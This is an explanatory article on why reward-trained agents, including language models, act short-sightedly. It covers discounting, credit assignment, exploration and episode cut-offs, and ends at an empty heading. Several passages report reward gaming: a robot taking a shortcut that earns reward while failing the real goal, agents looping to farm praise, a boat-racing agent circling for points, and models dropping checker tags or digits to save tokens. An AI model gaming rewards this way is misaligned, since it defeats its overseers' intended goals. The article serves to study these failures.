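# Delayed rewards and short-term shortcuts in reward-trained agents

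## How agents are trained on reward, and four reasons they act short-sightedly

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on is called its environment. After the agent acts, the training process returns a number that grades what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that highly graded behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play video games, drive cars and steer stratospheric balloons, and in the 2020s it became a standard part of building language models.

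Agents trained this way sometimes take an immediate gain that leads to a larger loss later. This is usually called myopia, a term that covers several unrelated faults. An objective, a training method or a behaviour is myopic if it takes no account of consequences beyond a short horizon. An agent can behave myopically even when its objective counts every later loss in full.

### A delivery robot

A delivery robot can check its battery before it sets out and recharge if the charge is low, or it can skip the check and leave at once. Skipping earns a reward of 1 because the parcel arrives sooner, but if the robot then breaks down k steps later, it loses 10. In the simplest version of the example, the battery is low, so skipping the check always leads to a breakdown. Checking and recharging earns 0 and prevents the breakdown. All other rewards are the same either way, so they can be ignored.

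The robot's state is the situation it acts in: its position, its load, its charge. An action is what it does in one step, and its policy is the rule that leads from states to actions, either firmly or with probabilities. Reward is the number the training process gives for what the robot did. An episode, in the definition of Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out; for the robot, take it to be one shift. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones possibly weighted less:

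G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Skipping the check therefore has a return of 1 − 10γᵏ. If γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's weight, and the return is −9. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the robot can expect from s onward if it keeps to its policy. A robot driving off on a nearly flat battery is in a state of low value although nothing bad has happened yet. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that values are useful because they turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. The agent has to learn them from experience, and the learned estimate is its value function, or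 critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone that relays a wireless network hovers over a dense crowd of users on a low battery. Staying there brings the most immediate reward, but leaving to recharge may bring the highest return over the mission.

Some agents also have a world model, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. A planner uses these predictions to compare the consequences of several courses of action before the agent commits to one. A reactive policy is a learned mapping directly from situations to actions, without this comparison.

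A reactive agent can act far-sightedly if the values it acts on include later rewards. A robot that always takes the action with the highest true expected return will check its battery without ever picturing a breakdown, because that return already reflects the breakdown's effect on later rewards. A reactive agent becomes short-sighted when its scores cover only the next step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a small Llama language model that answered questions by hopping from fact to fact in a database. The researchers kept the model and the scoring fixed and changed only the rule for choosing the next hop. Taking the best-scoring hop led the agent at high rates into traps, which were hops that scored well immediately but led to poor regions of the database. Simulating some hops ahead made this much rarer. When the researchers forced a correct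 first hop, the rules did equally well. The harm therefore came from the first choice and from scores that left out what followed. In principle, a better-trained score could have included those later consequences.

### The same terms for a language model

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows the usual loop of action, new state and reward with a language model as the policy. It then shows a variant in which language models also replace the environment, producing the next state and the reward.

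What counts as one step depends on the task. Zhang (2026) distinguishes two cases in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers. When a model works on a mathematics problem, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (fragments of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives one reward, after it answers. When a model browses the web or runs code, one action is a whole turn, and the model can't see much of the state, such as the contents of a server. Tasks with tools also tend to run longer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on a set of competition problems from 2025, while agents with tools take from 10 to over 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

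An agent can receive an outcome reward, given once for the final result, or step-level rewards, which grade each step. The general formula in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) allows for both. It gives a reward for completing the task, may give one for progress along the way, and otherwise gives zero. Many systems use only the outcome reward. For example, *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a single reward for success at the end of the episode in both tool use and coding.

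Systems that share a name differ even in how they treat delayed rewards. Zhang and colleagues write the objective for such agents as a discounted sum with γ below 1. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) lists a discount factor in its formal set-up but trains only on the final reward, so a success after forty turns is worth as much as a success after four. Older training on human preferences is a limiting case because the episode ends after one reply. The reward can reflect the reply's later effects only if the grader foresaw them.

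The training update raises the probability of actions that came before a high return and lowers the probability of those that came before a low one. Returns are usually measured against a baseline, which a critic can supply. *TRACE* (2026) describes a common alternative, which runs the same prompt several times and compares the final rewards, so it needs no critic at that stage. This comparison can rank a successful run above a failed one, but it cannot tell a useful tool call from a redundant or harmful one within the same run. In Zhang's illustration, a wrong call at the third turn and the dozens of correct actions after it each receive the same penalty.

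### Four routes to a skipped check

Suppose the finished robot skips the check every morning and breaks down thirty steps later. At least four training histories end there.

In one of them, the objective itself discounts future rewards, with γ = 0.9. Over thirty steps, a loss of 10 shrinks to about 0.42, so skipping has a return of about 0.58 and checking has 0, and a robot that learns to skip has learned what the objective rewards. A short optimization horizon, the number of steps of future reward that the training update counts for each action, has the same effect. If the update counts twenty steps and adds no estimate of later rewards, the breakdown thirty steps later has no effect on it. The section on discounting calculates how large γ must be for a given delay.

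Even if γ is 1, so that the loss counts in full, and the robot tries both courses many times, it may still fail at credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Thirty other actions lie between the skipped check and the breakdown, such as taking a ramp, a detour or a wet street, and some breakdowns on other days have nothing to do with the battery. Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The averages would single out the skipped check over endless shifts, but the robot had too few shifts for that. It didn't need to trace the gain of 1, which arrived in the same step as the choice.

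The robot may also act short-sightedly because it has never tried the whole patient course. Checking helps only if the robot then drives to the charger and waits there. If it checks and then wanders off, it gives up the reward of 1 and still breaks down, for a return of −10, which is worse than the −9 it gets by acting hastily. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a test with this structure, called Deep Sea. The agent descends a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each row. Each move right incurs a penalty of 0.01/N and each move left is free, but an agent that moves right every time collects a reward of 1 at the bottom. The small penalties discourage the agent from going right, and an agent that moves at random reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for ten rows and one in a million billion for fifty.

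Such an agent needs a reason to explore. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) provides one by blending the reward with a measure of the agent's uncertainty. The less the agent knows about an action, the more weight the uncertainty term gets, and the ordinary reward comes to dominate as evidence accumulates.

In the remaining history, the robot learns correctly and without discounting, but training stops counting its reward when the parcel arrives at step twenty, and the breakdown comes at step thirty. Training therefore records a gain of 1 and no loss, even though somebody still has to fetch the robot. Skipping has become a shortcut, a way to collect reward without bringing about the result that the reward was supposed to stand for. Bista warns that a badly designed reward can produce behaviour like this, which is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong".

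### Sorting the causes

The first step in diagnosing why an agent skips the check is to ask whether the best possible policy for the reward as given would skip it too. Here "as given" covers everything the training process counts, including the discount factor and when the episode ends. If that policy would skip the check, the objective or the reward is at fault, and a better learner would only skip it more reliably. If it would not, the objective already favours checking, but the agent has not learned to do it.

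| What happened in training | Best policy for the reward as given | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective discounted the late loss | Skips | A higher γ or a longer optimization horizon | More practice on the same objective |
| The robot could not trace the loss to the skipped check | Checks | Better credit assignment, or far more shifts | A higher γ, since it is already 1 |
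| The robot never completed the patient course | Checks | Better exploration, or demonstrations of the whole course | Finer tracing of the losses it already has |
| The account closed before the breakdown | Skips | Keeping the account open longer, or charging for the risk at once | A higher γ, better tracing or more exploration |

Answering yes does not always mean there is a fault. If only one skipped check in twenty led to a breakdown, the expected loss from skipping a check would be 0.5, and skipping would be the right choice even with every later reward counted in full. The question makes sense only if someone has already decided, independently of the reward, which outcome they want.

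Watching the robot doesn't reveal which of the four histories produced its behaviour, because in all of them it skips the same check, makes the same drive and breaks down in the same way. Osband and colleagues also measure only outward behaviour, but they vary the environment to tell the causes apart. Besides Deep Sea, their suite has a chain of choices that tests the discounting horizon, and an "umbrella" problem in which only the first decision matters and a long run of irrelevant events follows it. DQN, an algorithm that became known for learning Atari games, did quite well on the credit assignment tests and extremely poorly on exploration. A variant built to estimate its own uncertainty scored almost the same as DQN everywhere except on exploration, where it did far better. These are toy problems from 2019, so they reveal little about how often each fault occurs in large systems, but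 the results show that an agent can have one of the two learning faults without the other. However, the suite files its discounting test under credit assignment, so its summary score for credit assignment mixes a fault of the objective with a fault of learning.

The sorting question leaves two possible reasons for the robot's behavior, and an engineer can use the training records to tell which applies. When the best policy skips, the engineer can look for the −10. If it appears in the record, discounting has shrunk it, and if it is missing, rewards stopped being counted too early. When the best policy checks, the engineer can look for completed patient shifts. If there are plenty, the robot had the evidence but failed to trace the loss, and if there are none, it never had the evidence.

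Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model that works through a hundred turns. A partial substitute is to write one patient run by hand and score it under the training objective. If it scores higher than the agent's usual runs, the agent's behavior is not optimal and the problem is in the learning. If it scores lower, the problem is more likely in the objective or the reward, though a better patient run might still exist.

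An agent can have several of these faults at once, and fixing one can expose another. Suppose the engineers keep counting the robot's rewards until step thirty, so that the breakdown is included. The best policy now checks the battery. But the robot has to connect the loss to a choice made thirty steps earlier, which it never had to do when the loss wasn't counted, and it may keep skipping the check because it fails to make that connection. Chen and colleagues observe the same difficulty across the literature on language-model agents, where longer tasks make it harder to learn about any one step from a single reward at the end.

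## Discounting: when the objective itself prefers sooner reward

The delay at which discounting makes the robot skip its battery check depends on γ. Skipping returns 1 − 10γᵏ, so it beats checking when 10γᵏ is below 1, which happens when the delay k is longer than ln 10 / (−ln γ). The table shows the smallest whole number of steps that meets this condition. The last column shows the same figure for a robot that loses 1,000 in a breakdown instead of 10.

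| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Skipping pays from (loss of 10) | Skipping pays from (loss of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22 steps | 66 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 230 steps | 688 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2,302 steps | 6,905 steps |

An engineer who knows the delay k can solve the formula for γ. The robot checks only if γ is above 0.1^(1/k), which is about 0.926 for a breakdown after 30 steps and 0.9977 for one after 1,000.

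The second column gives the effective horizon, a common rule of thumb for how far ahead a discounted objective reaches. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99 an endless stream is worth as much as a hundred undiscounted steps. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. A reward that arrives at the horizon keeps about 37% of its weight, which is why the robot with γ = 0.9 keeps checking for delays up to 21 steps, about twice its effective horizon. Larger penalties extend this reach slowly. Making the robot's penalty a hundred times larger only triples the delay at which it does better by skipping the check.

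Small changes in γ have a large effect when γ is near 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 adds over 10% to the value of a constant stream of reward. The horizon is also measured in steps, not seconds. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite a system with γ = 0.99 and 5-millisecond steps, where a reward one second away has a weight of about 0.134. If the delivery robot made decisions at that rate, it would disregard any breakdown more than 1.15 seconds ahead.

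### Why no γ is safe in advance

For a breakdown after thirty steps, any γ above 0.926 makes checking the better choice, and raising γ further never changes this. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that at least one such policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The proof uses the fact that the difference in return between two policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it crosses zero only finitely many times, so the ranking of the two policies stays fixed after the last crossing below 1. For the robot, the difference is 1 − 10γᵏ, which crosses zero once.

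*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. The paper shows that this threshold always exists for finite problems and derives an upper bound on it, but computing the bound requires a full description of the environment, which a learning agent usually doesn't have at the start.

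The "distracting long horizon" problems in Denis (2019), *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the discount factor γ matters. In these problems, an agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps with no reward to a place where it collects 1 at every step. Staying has the higher return whenever ε is greater than γᴴ. If ε is 0.01, a γ of 0.99 is large enough to make walking the better choice only for distances up to 458 steps. An engineer who knows the distance and both rewards can work out a sufficient γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three is not enough, because for any γ the engineer picks, some problem consistent with the known values makes the agent stay where it is forever.

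Setting γ above the threshold does not guarantee success either, because just above it the good and bad policies have almost the same value. Denis ran a standard learning algorithm on a problem whose threshold was about 0.847. With γ less than a ten-billionth above the threshold and an error tolerance of 0.05, all five runs ended up with the small reward. With γ = 0.85, all five found the large one, even though the tolerance was looser. The delivery robot has the same problem. With γ = 0.93 and a breakdown after thirty steps, skipping has a return of −0.13 and checking has a return of 0, whereas without discounting the gap would be 9. A critic that is off by 0.2 can therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

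### Reasons to discount

One justification for discounting treats γ as the chance of surviving each step. If every step carries a 1% risk that the episode ends and nothing further counts, a reward t steps away arrives with probability 0.99ᵗ, so discounting by 0.99 gives the correct expected return. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, states that exponential discounting corresponds to a risk that is known and constant. The robot's risk is neither, since skipping the check causes the breakdown. This reasoning also justifies a γ of 0.9 only if something unrelated to the robot's choices ends about 96% of shifts within thirty steps, which the engineer could check in the shift records. If the training environment already ends episodes at random, discounting counts the same risk twice.

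Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite. Over an endless run, a reward of 1 per step and a reward of 2 per step both add up to infinity, so plain sums can't rank them. The robot doesn't need discounting for this reason, because its shift ends. Tasks with no set end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, do have this problem, but Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting fails to supply a proper objective for them.

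Naik and colleagues start from the usual definition, under which the optimal policy has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large problems require function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network covers all the states with far fewer adjustable numbers, so changing its choice in one state changes its choices in others. Of the policies the model can represent, one may do better in some states, such as in the depot, and another in others, such as on the road. The definition then ranks neither above the other, and comparing them requires weighting the states. Putting all the weight on the starting state makes the first moments of an endless run count far too much. If each state is instead weighted by how often the policy visits it, the expected reward is the same average, r̄, at every future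 step. The discounted sum is then r̄/(1−γ), so policies rank by average reward whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues conclude that engineers should maximize average reward directly.

The paper's title is stronger than this argument supports. If an engineer fixes the weights, for instance by specifying the starting states, the discounted objective is well defined, and training in episodes does this. The argument is strongest for agents that run without a natural end, though Naik and colleagues would extend it to very long episodes, which they regard as not truly episodic. Average reward has its own problems. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that it can jump after a tiny change in the policy, which hampers methods that learn by small adjustments. It is also unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times, such as a single breakdown in an endless run.

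In practice, the strongest reason to discount is lower variance. A return summed over many steps includes unrelated events, which add noise that discounting reduces. (The section on credit assignment explains λ, another parameter that affects this noise.) Denis discusses an earlier bound on how much worse a policy can be when it is trained with a low γ on a problem that calls for a higher one, γ*. The first part of the bound comes from limited experience. It is smaller for a lower γ and shrinks as data accumulates. The second part is the largest possible reward times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ*) − 1/(1−γ), and more data doesn't reduce it. If γ is 0.9 and γ* is 0.99, the second part is 90 times the largest reward, while no policy's return can exceed 100 times that reward. This is a worst case, and with little data a lower γ may still produce the better policy.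 For the robot, however, a γ of 0.9 suppresses the breakdown along with the noise of thirty steps.

### A discount that varies

Pitis asks whether a rational designer has any reason to use one fixed γ, and derives the answer from seven axioms. They concern preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy that the agent will follow from there. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

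- The designer never prefers each of two prospects to the other.
- If A is not better than B and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
- Mixing two options with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged.
- No prospect is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The other three deal with time:

- Two policies that lead to identical behaviour are equally good.
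- The ranking of two plans is the same just before and just after the action that precedes them.
- What the policy does after step n matters less and less as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis proves that the utility of taking action a in state s has the form

U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of what follows).

Γ plays the role of γ, but it can vary by state and action, and it can even exceed 1 in places as long as the weight on the distant future fades in the long run. The axioms therefore permit a fixed γ but don't require one. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, worth 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down a level but never climb up. These preferences satisfy the axioms, but no fixed γ reproduces them, because rewards that give the best plans their correct values put two of the paths in the wrong order.

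An engineer can still get the best policy with any γ below 1 by changing the rewards. Pitis's method sets the reward for an action to the best utility available with that action, minus γ times the best utility available afterwards. For the robot with γ = 0.9, where the true loss counts in full, the method gives a reward of 0 for skipping, −1 for every step driven on the flat battery and the original −10 at the breakdown. The discounted return of skipping is then −9 however long the delay. But the method requires the true utilities, so it helps only an engineer who already knows how much loss the flat battery will cause. It also guarantees the right order only for the best policy, which a trained agent rarely reaches. Pitis left practical tests to later work. *AdaGamma* (2026) is a recent proposal for discounting that depends on the state.

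### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

People and animals often discount hyperbolically instead. In the simplest case, a reward R that arrives after t steps is worth R/(1+t). A reward of 1 now is worth 1, and a reward of 2 in three steps is worth 2/4 = 0.5, so the agent takes the 1. If both rewards are five steps further away, the order reverses, because 1 in five steps is worth 1/6, or about 0.17, and 2 in eight steps is worth 2/9, or about 0.22.

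This can't happen under exponential discounting, because the extra five steps multiply both values by γ⁵, so the later reward is worth 2γ³ times the sooner one in both cases. An exponential discounter with γ below about 0.79 takes the reward of 1 at any distance, and one with a higher γ always waits for the 2.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the delivery robot would also fail by planning the check at the start of every shift and then skipping it at the door. Suppose the breakdown comes thirty steps after the skipped check. At the door, skipping gains 1 and the breakdown is discounted to a loss of 10/31, for a net value of about 0.68, so the robot skips. Three steps earlier, the gain is worth 1/4 and the loss 10/34, so the robot plans to check. This reversal violates Pitis's axiom that plans keep their ranking from one moment to the next.

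The hyperbolic formula nonetheless has a rational justification, which Ali traces to work by Peter Sozou in 1998. If an agent does not know the risk per step, each step without an accident is evidence that the risk is low. When its uncertainty about the risk h follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, averaging the survival probability e^(−ht) over h gives exactly 1/(1+t). Later work approximated hyperbolic discounting by learning values for many γ at once. Ali reports better results than standard methods in environments that change from one level to the next, though in related experiments learning over several horizons was not enough by itself. Hyperbolic discounting also lacks one advantage of exponential discounting, a finite sum of weights, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … adds up to infinity.

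### When a high γ makes things worse

Although a higher γ has made the robot more careful in every example so far, older experiments found the opposite for agents whose reward comes from a person watching them. Human trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative. In earlier studies that Knox and Stone reviewed, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including some whose agents were playing Tetris very badly. Suppose a supervisor rewards the delivery robot for driving well, and the episode ends on delivery. If a lap round the block earns slightly more praise than blame, then at γ = 1 the robot does best by circling forever, since arriving would stop the praise. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Setting γ to 0.99 may not fix it, because a loop that earns 0.5 per step is still worth 50, which can be more than the reward for reaching the goal.

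Knox and Stone first tested this with reward models from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. Those people had trained an agent that maximized only immediate reward, which may have affected how they gave reward. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had 42 people train an agent in a small grid maze, each with one of five discount factors used from the start. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop with net positive reward.

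The problem can be remedied without a low γ. In Knox and Stone (2014), *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and its rewards kept counting, so arriving no longer meant losing future reward. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned well, and their training carried over better when the maze changed. The problem partly returned when the agent updated its values mainly near its current position, as many learning algorithms do. These were small tasks with rewards from a keyboard, so they are weak evidence of how common such loops are in current systems, but they do show that a long horizon magnifies the effect of a badly placed reward. Denis suggests that γ was too low in a boat-racing agent trained by OpenAI, which drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. If circling earned reward on every lap and finishing ended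 the rewards, a higher γ would have made the problem worse.

### Language models and γ = 1

Discounting looks like a poor explanation for shortcuts in language models, because developers usually train them without it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes γ = 1 as standard, since every response has a finite length and its total reward can't grow without limit. Even a slight discount, such as γ = 0.9999, would cut the final reward to a tenth over DeepSeek-R1's average of 23,000 tokens.

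*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes training that treats a whole interaction, including tool calls, as a single action. There are then no later actions to discount, so the discount factor γ is fixed at 1. If each turn were a separate action, γ = 0.99 would still leave about two thirds of the reward after forty turns.

The objection therefore holds when a model is trained with γ = 1 and the later loss falls within the episode. If such a model takes the quick gain, the discount factor is not the reason. But even with γ = 1, a loss after the episode ends carries no weight, and developers can reintroduce a preference for speed in other ways. A small penalty per token has the same effect as discounting when the only other reward is for a correct final answer. Liu and colleagues observe that some developers tune the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient. An engineer who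 finds γ = 1 in the settings should also check for token penalties and turn limits.

Some developers also want agents to prefer speed. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer guesses, approaching the roughly 5.6 turns that binary search takes by halving the remaining range each time.

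Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to the long reasoning that models write before an answer. For γ close to 1, they show that the discounted return is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)],

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the successful attempts. When γ is close enough to 1, differences in p dominate, and length only breaks ties. A Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore as accurate as any available policy and, among equally accurate ones, the shortest. If γ is too low, the order of priorities breaks down. Suppose one way of solving a problem succeeds 60% of the time in 1,000 tokens and another succeeds 90% of the time in 3,000. With γ = 0.9999 the longer method has the higher return, and with γ = 0.9997 the shorter one does.

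The researchers multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token and left the reward for correct formatting undiscounted. They also penalized large departures from a recent version of the model, because a model rewarded for brevity can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. They gave the discounted runs extra attempts where needed, so that these runs learned from an amount of text comparable to the undiscounted runs. The table shows some of the results on mathematics tests.

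| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% → 91.07% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% → 81.07% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% → 64.55% | 491 → 385 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% → 19.33% | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% → 35.67% | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13% → 34.76% | 798 → 684 |

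Across all twelve comparisons, responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy held up partly because of how γ was selected. For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ, kept those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results show that the researchers could find a suitable γ by trial for these fairly small models, but not that a γ chosen beforehand would have preserved accuracy. In a separate test on a Qwen3 model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

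Discounting the whole response, and not just the reasoning, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the automatic checker needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

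## Credit assignment: when a late result cannot be traced to its cause

A robot trained with γ = 1 gives a breakdown full weight however late it comes, but it still has to learn that skipping the battery check caused it. Pignatelli and colleagues trace this problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that each final success is "associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Learning algorithms carry a late result back to an early choice in two basic ways. Temporal-difference learning passes it back from each state to the one before, which is slow and lets errors build up. Learning from whole returns credits every action with everything that followed it, which is noisy.

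### Passing the loss back one step at a time

One-step temporal-difference learning updates the value of a state as soon as the agent has taken one more step. It compares the old estimate V(s) with the reward r that the agent has just received plus the estimated value of the next state s′:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The difference δ, called the temporal-difference error, measures how far the result of the step differed from the estimate. The algorithm adds αδ to V(s), where the learning rate α scales the correction.

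Suppose a chain of k states gives a reward R on leaving the last one, with γ = 1 and all estimates starting at zero. In the first episode only the last state's value changes, to αR, because every earlier state leads to a state whose estimate is still zero. In the second episode the second-to-last state's value becomes α²R. The first state's value stays at zero until episode k, when it becomes αᵏR. For k = 10 and α = 0.1, that is one ten-billionth of the reward.

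The estimate then grows faster because the values further along the chain have also been growing. With a fixed α, the first state reaches half its true value after about k/α episodes, or 100 in this example. For the robot, the value of driving off on a flat battery must fall to −1 to cancel the gain from skipping the check. If the breakdown comes at the end of a chain of thirty states, this takes about 235 shifts, all of which end in a breakdown. On the first shift, the gain of 1 already enters the estimate for skipping the check.

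Learning can be far slower if the learning rate shrinks to 1/n at the nth visit, which makes each estimate the plain average of all its past update targets. The estimate for the first of ten states then needs thousands of episodes to get halfway to its correct value, and each extra state multiplies that number by about 2.7. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates one-step learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay of the reward.

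These figures assume that the robot passes through the same states every time. On real streets most states never recur exactly, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones, and its errors enter the targets it learns from. Park, Frans and colleagues measured how such errors build up in a combination lock task in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). The lock is a chain of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The researchers supplied data that covered the whole chain evenly, so the agent did not need to explore.

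One experiment compared one-step learning with 64-step learning, which adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on an estimate, on chains of 256 to 4,096 states. One-step learning deteriorated faster as the chain grew. Its value estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors increased with distance from the end of the chain. Yet the two methods had similar temporal-difference errors (δ). An engineer who monitors only δ would therefore miss the fault, because a small δ shows only that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other, which is possible even when all of them are wrong.

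### Learning from whole returns

An agent can avoid this chain of estimates by waiting until the episode ends and crediting each action with the return that followed it. The breakdown then counts against the skipped check after a single shift, but it also counts against the ramp and everything else that came before it. The robot therefore has to average over many shifts to tell which action caused it.

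That average gets noisier as the episode gets longer. Suppose every step adds an unrelated random reward with a standard deviation of 1, from causes such as traffic lights and slow lifts. If these rewards are independent, the standard deviation of the return over T steps is √T, or about 5.5 for 30 steps and 32 for 1,000. The average returns from skipping and checking differ by 9. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the robot needs about 3 shifts of each kind when the episode has 30 steps and about 99 when it has 1,000. If only one skipped check in five leads to a breakdown, the average difference shrinks to 1, and the robot needs about 300 shifts of each kind for the short episode and 8,000 for the long one.

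Even unlimited data can fail to show whether an action helped if the records omit something that matters, as Zhang proves for agents that engineers judge from a text log alone. Suppose a robot checks its battery exactly on the days when a warning lamp is lit, the log leaves out the lamp, and every shift ends well. The robot might have broken down if it had skipped the check on a lamp day, in which case checking helps. Or a check on one of the other days might have made the delivery fail, in which case checking does harm. Both possibilities produce the same log, so engineers cannot determine from it whether checking helps or harms. They can find out by restoring the same state, trying both actions from it and comparing the average returns, which is usually possible in a simulator but not on a street.

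### A compromise between delay and noise

Many algorithms with a critic mix the two methods. Generalized advantage estimation scores an action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

δ₁ is the temporal-difference error one step later, δ₂ is the error two steps later, and so on. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the formula uses only the immediate error, and at λ = 1 it gives the whole return minus the critic's estimate.

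*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes λ = 0.95 as a common setting for language models. With γ = 1, this gives an error 100 steps later a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. While the robot's critic is still blank, λ works like a discount factor of 0.95, so skipping the check scores better than doing it if the breakdown is 45 or more steps away.

Unlike the effect of discounting, the short-sighted behaviour caused by a low λ disappears as the critic improves. Once the critic assigns −10 to driving on a flat battery, the temporal-difference error occurs in the same step as the skipped check, where it has full weight. The breakdown then produces no error, because the estimate already includes it.

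Critics used to train language models can stay wrong for a long time. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They began with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses a critic. The model's answers soon became much shorter, and only 5.6% of its attempts at the test problems were correct.

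The researchers found two faults. They had started the critic from a reward model, which gave low scores to unfinished answers. This credited early tokens with improvements they had not caused and pushed the model towards short answers. In addition, with λ = 0.95, the reward for the final answer hardly reached the beginning of a long one. The researchers therefore trained the critic on whole returns before the main training began and kept it at λ = 1 afterwards, with a lower λ for the policy. The score rose to 41.9%. They then varied λ for the policy alone:

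| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

The drop at 1.0 shows how much noise harms the policy even when its critic is sound. Noise affects the critic less, probably because the critic only has to fit an average. *VAPO* (2025) also separates the two settings.

### Fewer links in the chain

Passing a late reward back through a long chain of estimates is slow and error-prone, so Park and colleagues shorten the chain, which they call horizon reduction. In a lock with 4,096 states, one-step learning needs 4,096 links, while 64-step learning needs only 64. The optimization horizon stays the same, because rewards at the far end still count in full.

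They also tested the idea on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with recorded data ranging from 1 million to 1 billion steps. Standard methods levelled off far below a perfect score, and all failed completely at the hardest task, in which a robot arm must move many cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem. Using multi-step returns alone, with the same network, improved results on many tasks.

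The researchers' method, SHARSA, also divides the policy in two: one part chooses a subgoal several steps ahead, and the other works out how to reach it. It was the only method with non-trivial results on all four tasks, although no method mastered all four. Multi-step returns also have a drawback. They credit an action with the results of whatever the recorded behaviour did next, so they implicitly assume that this behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches. For example, if a robot was recorded checking its battery and then wandering off, a 30-step learner would learn from that recording that checking is bad.

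### Why agents find near rewards first

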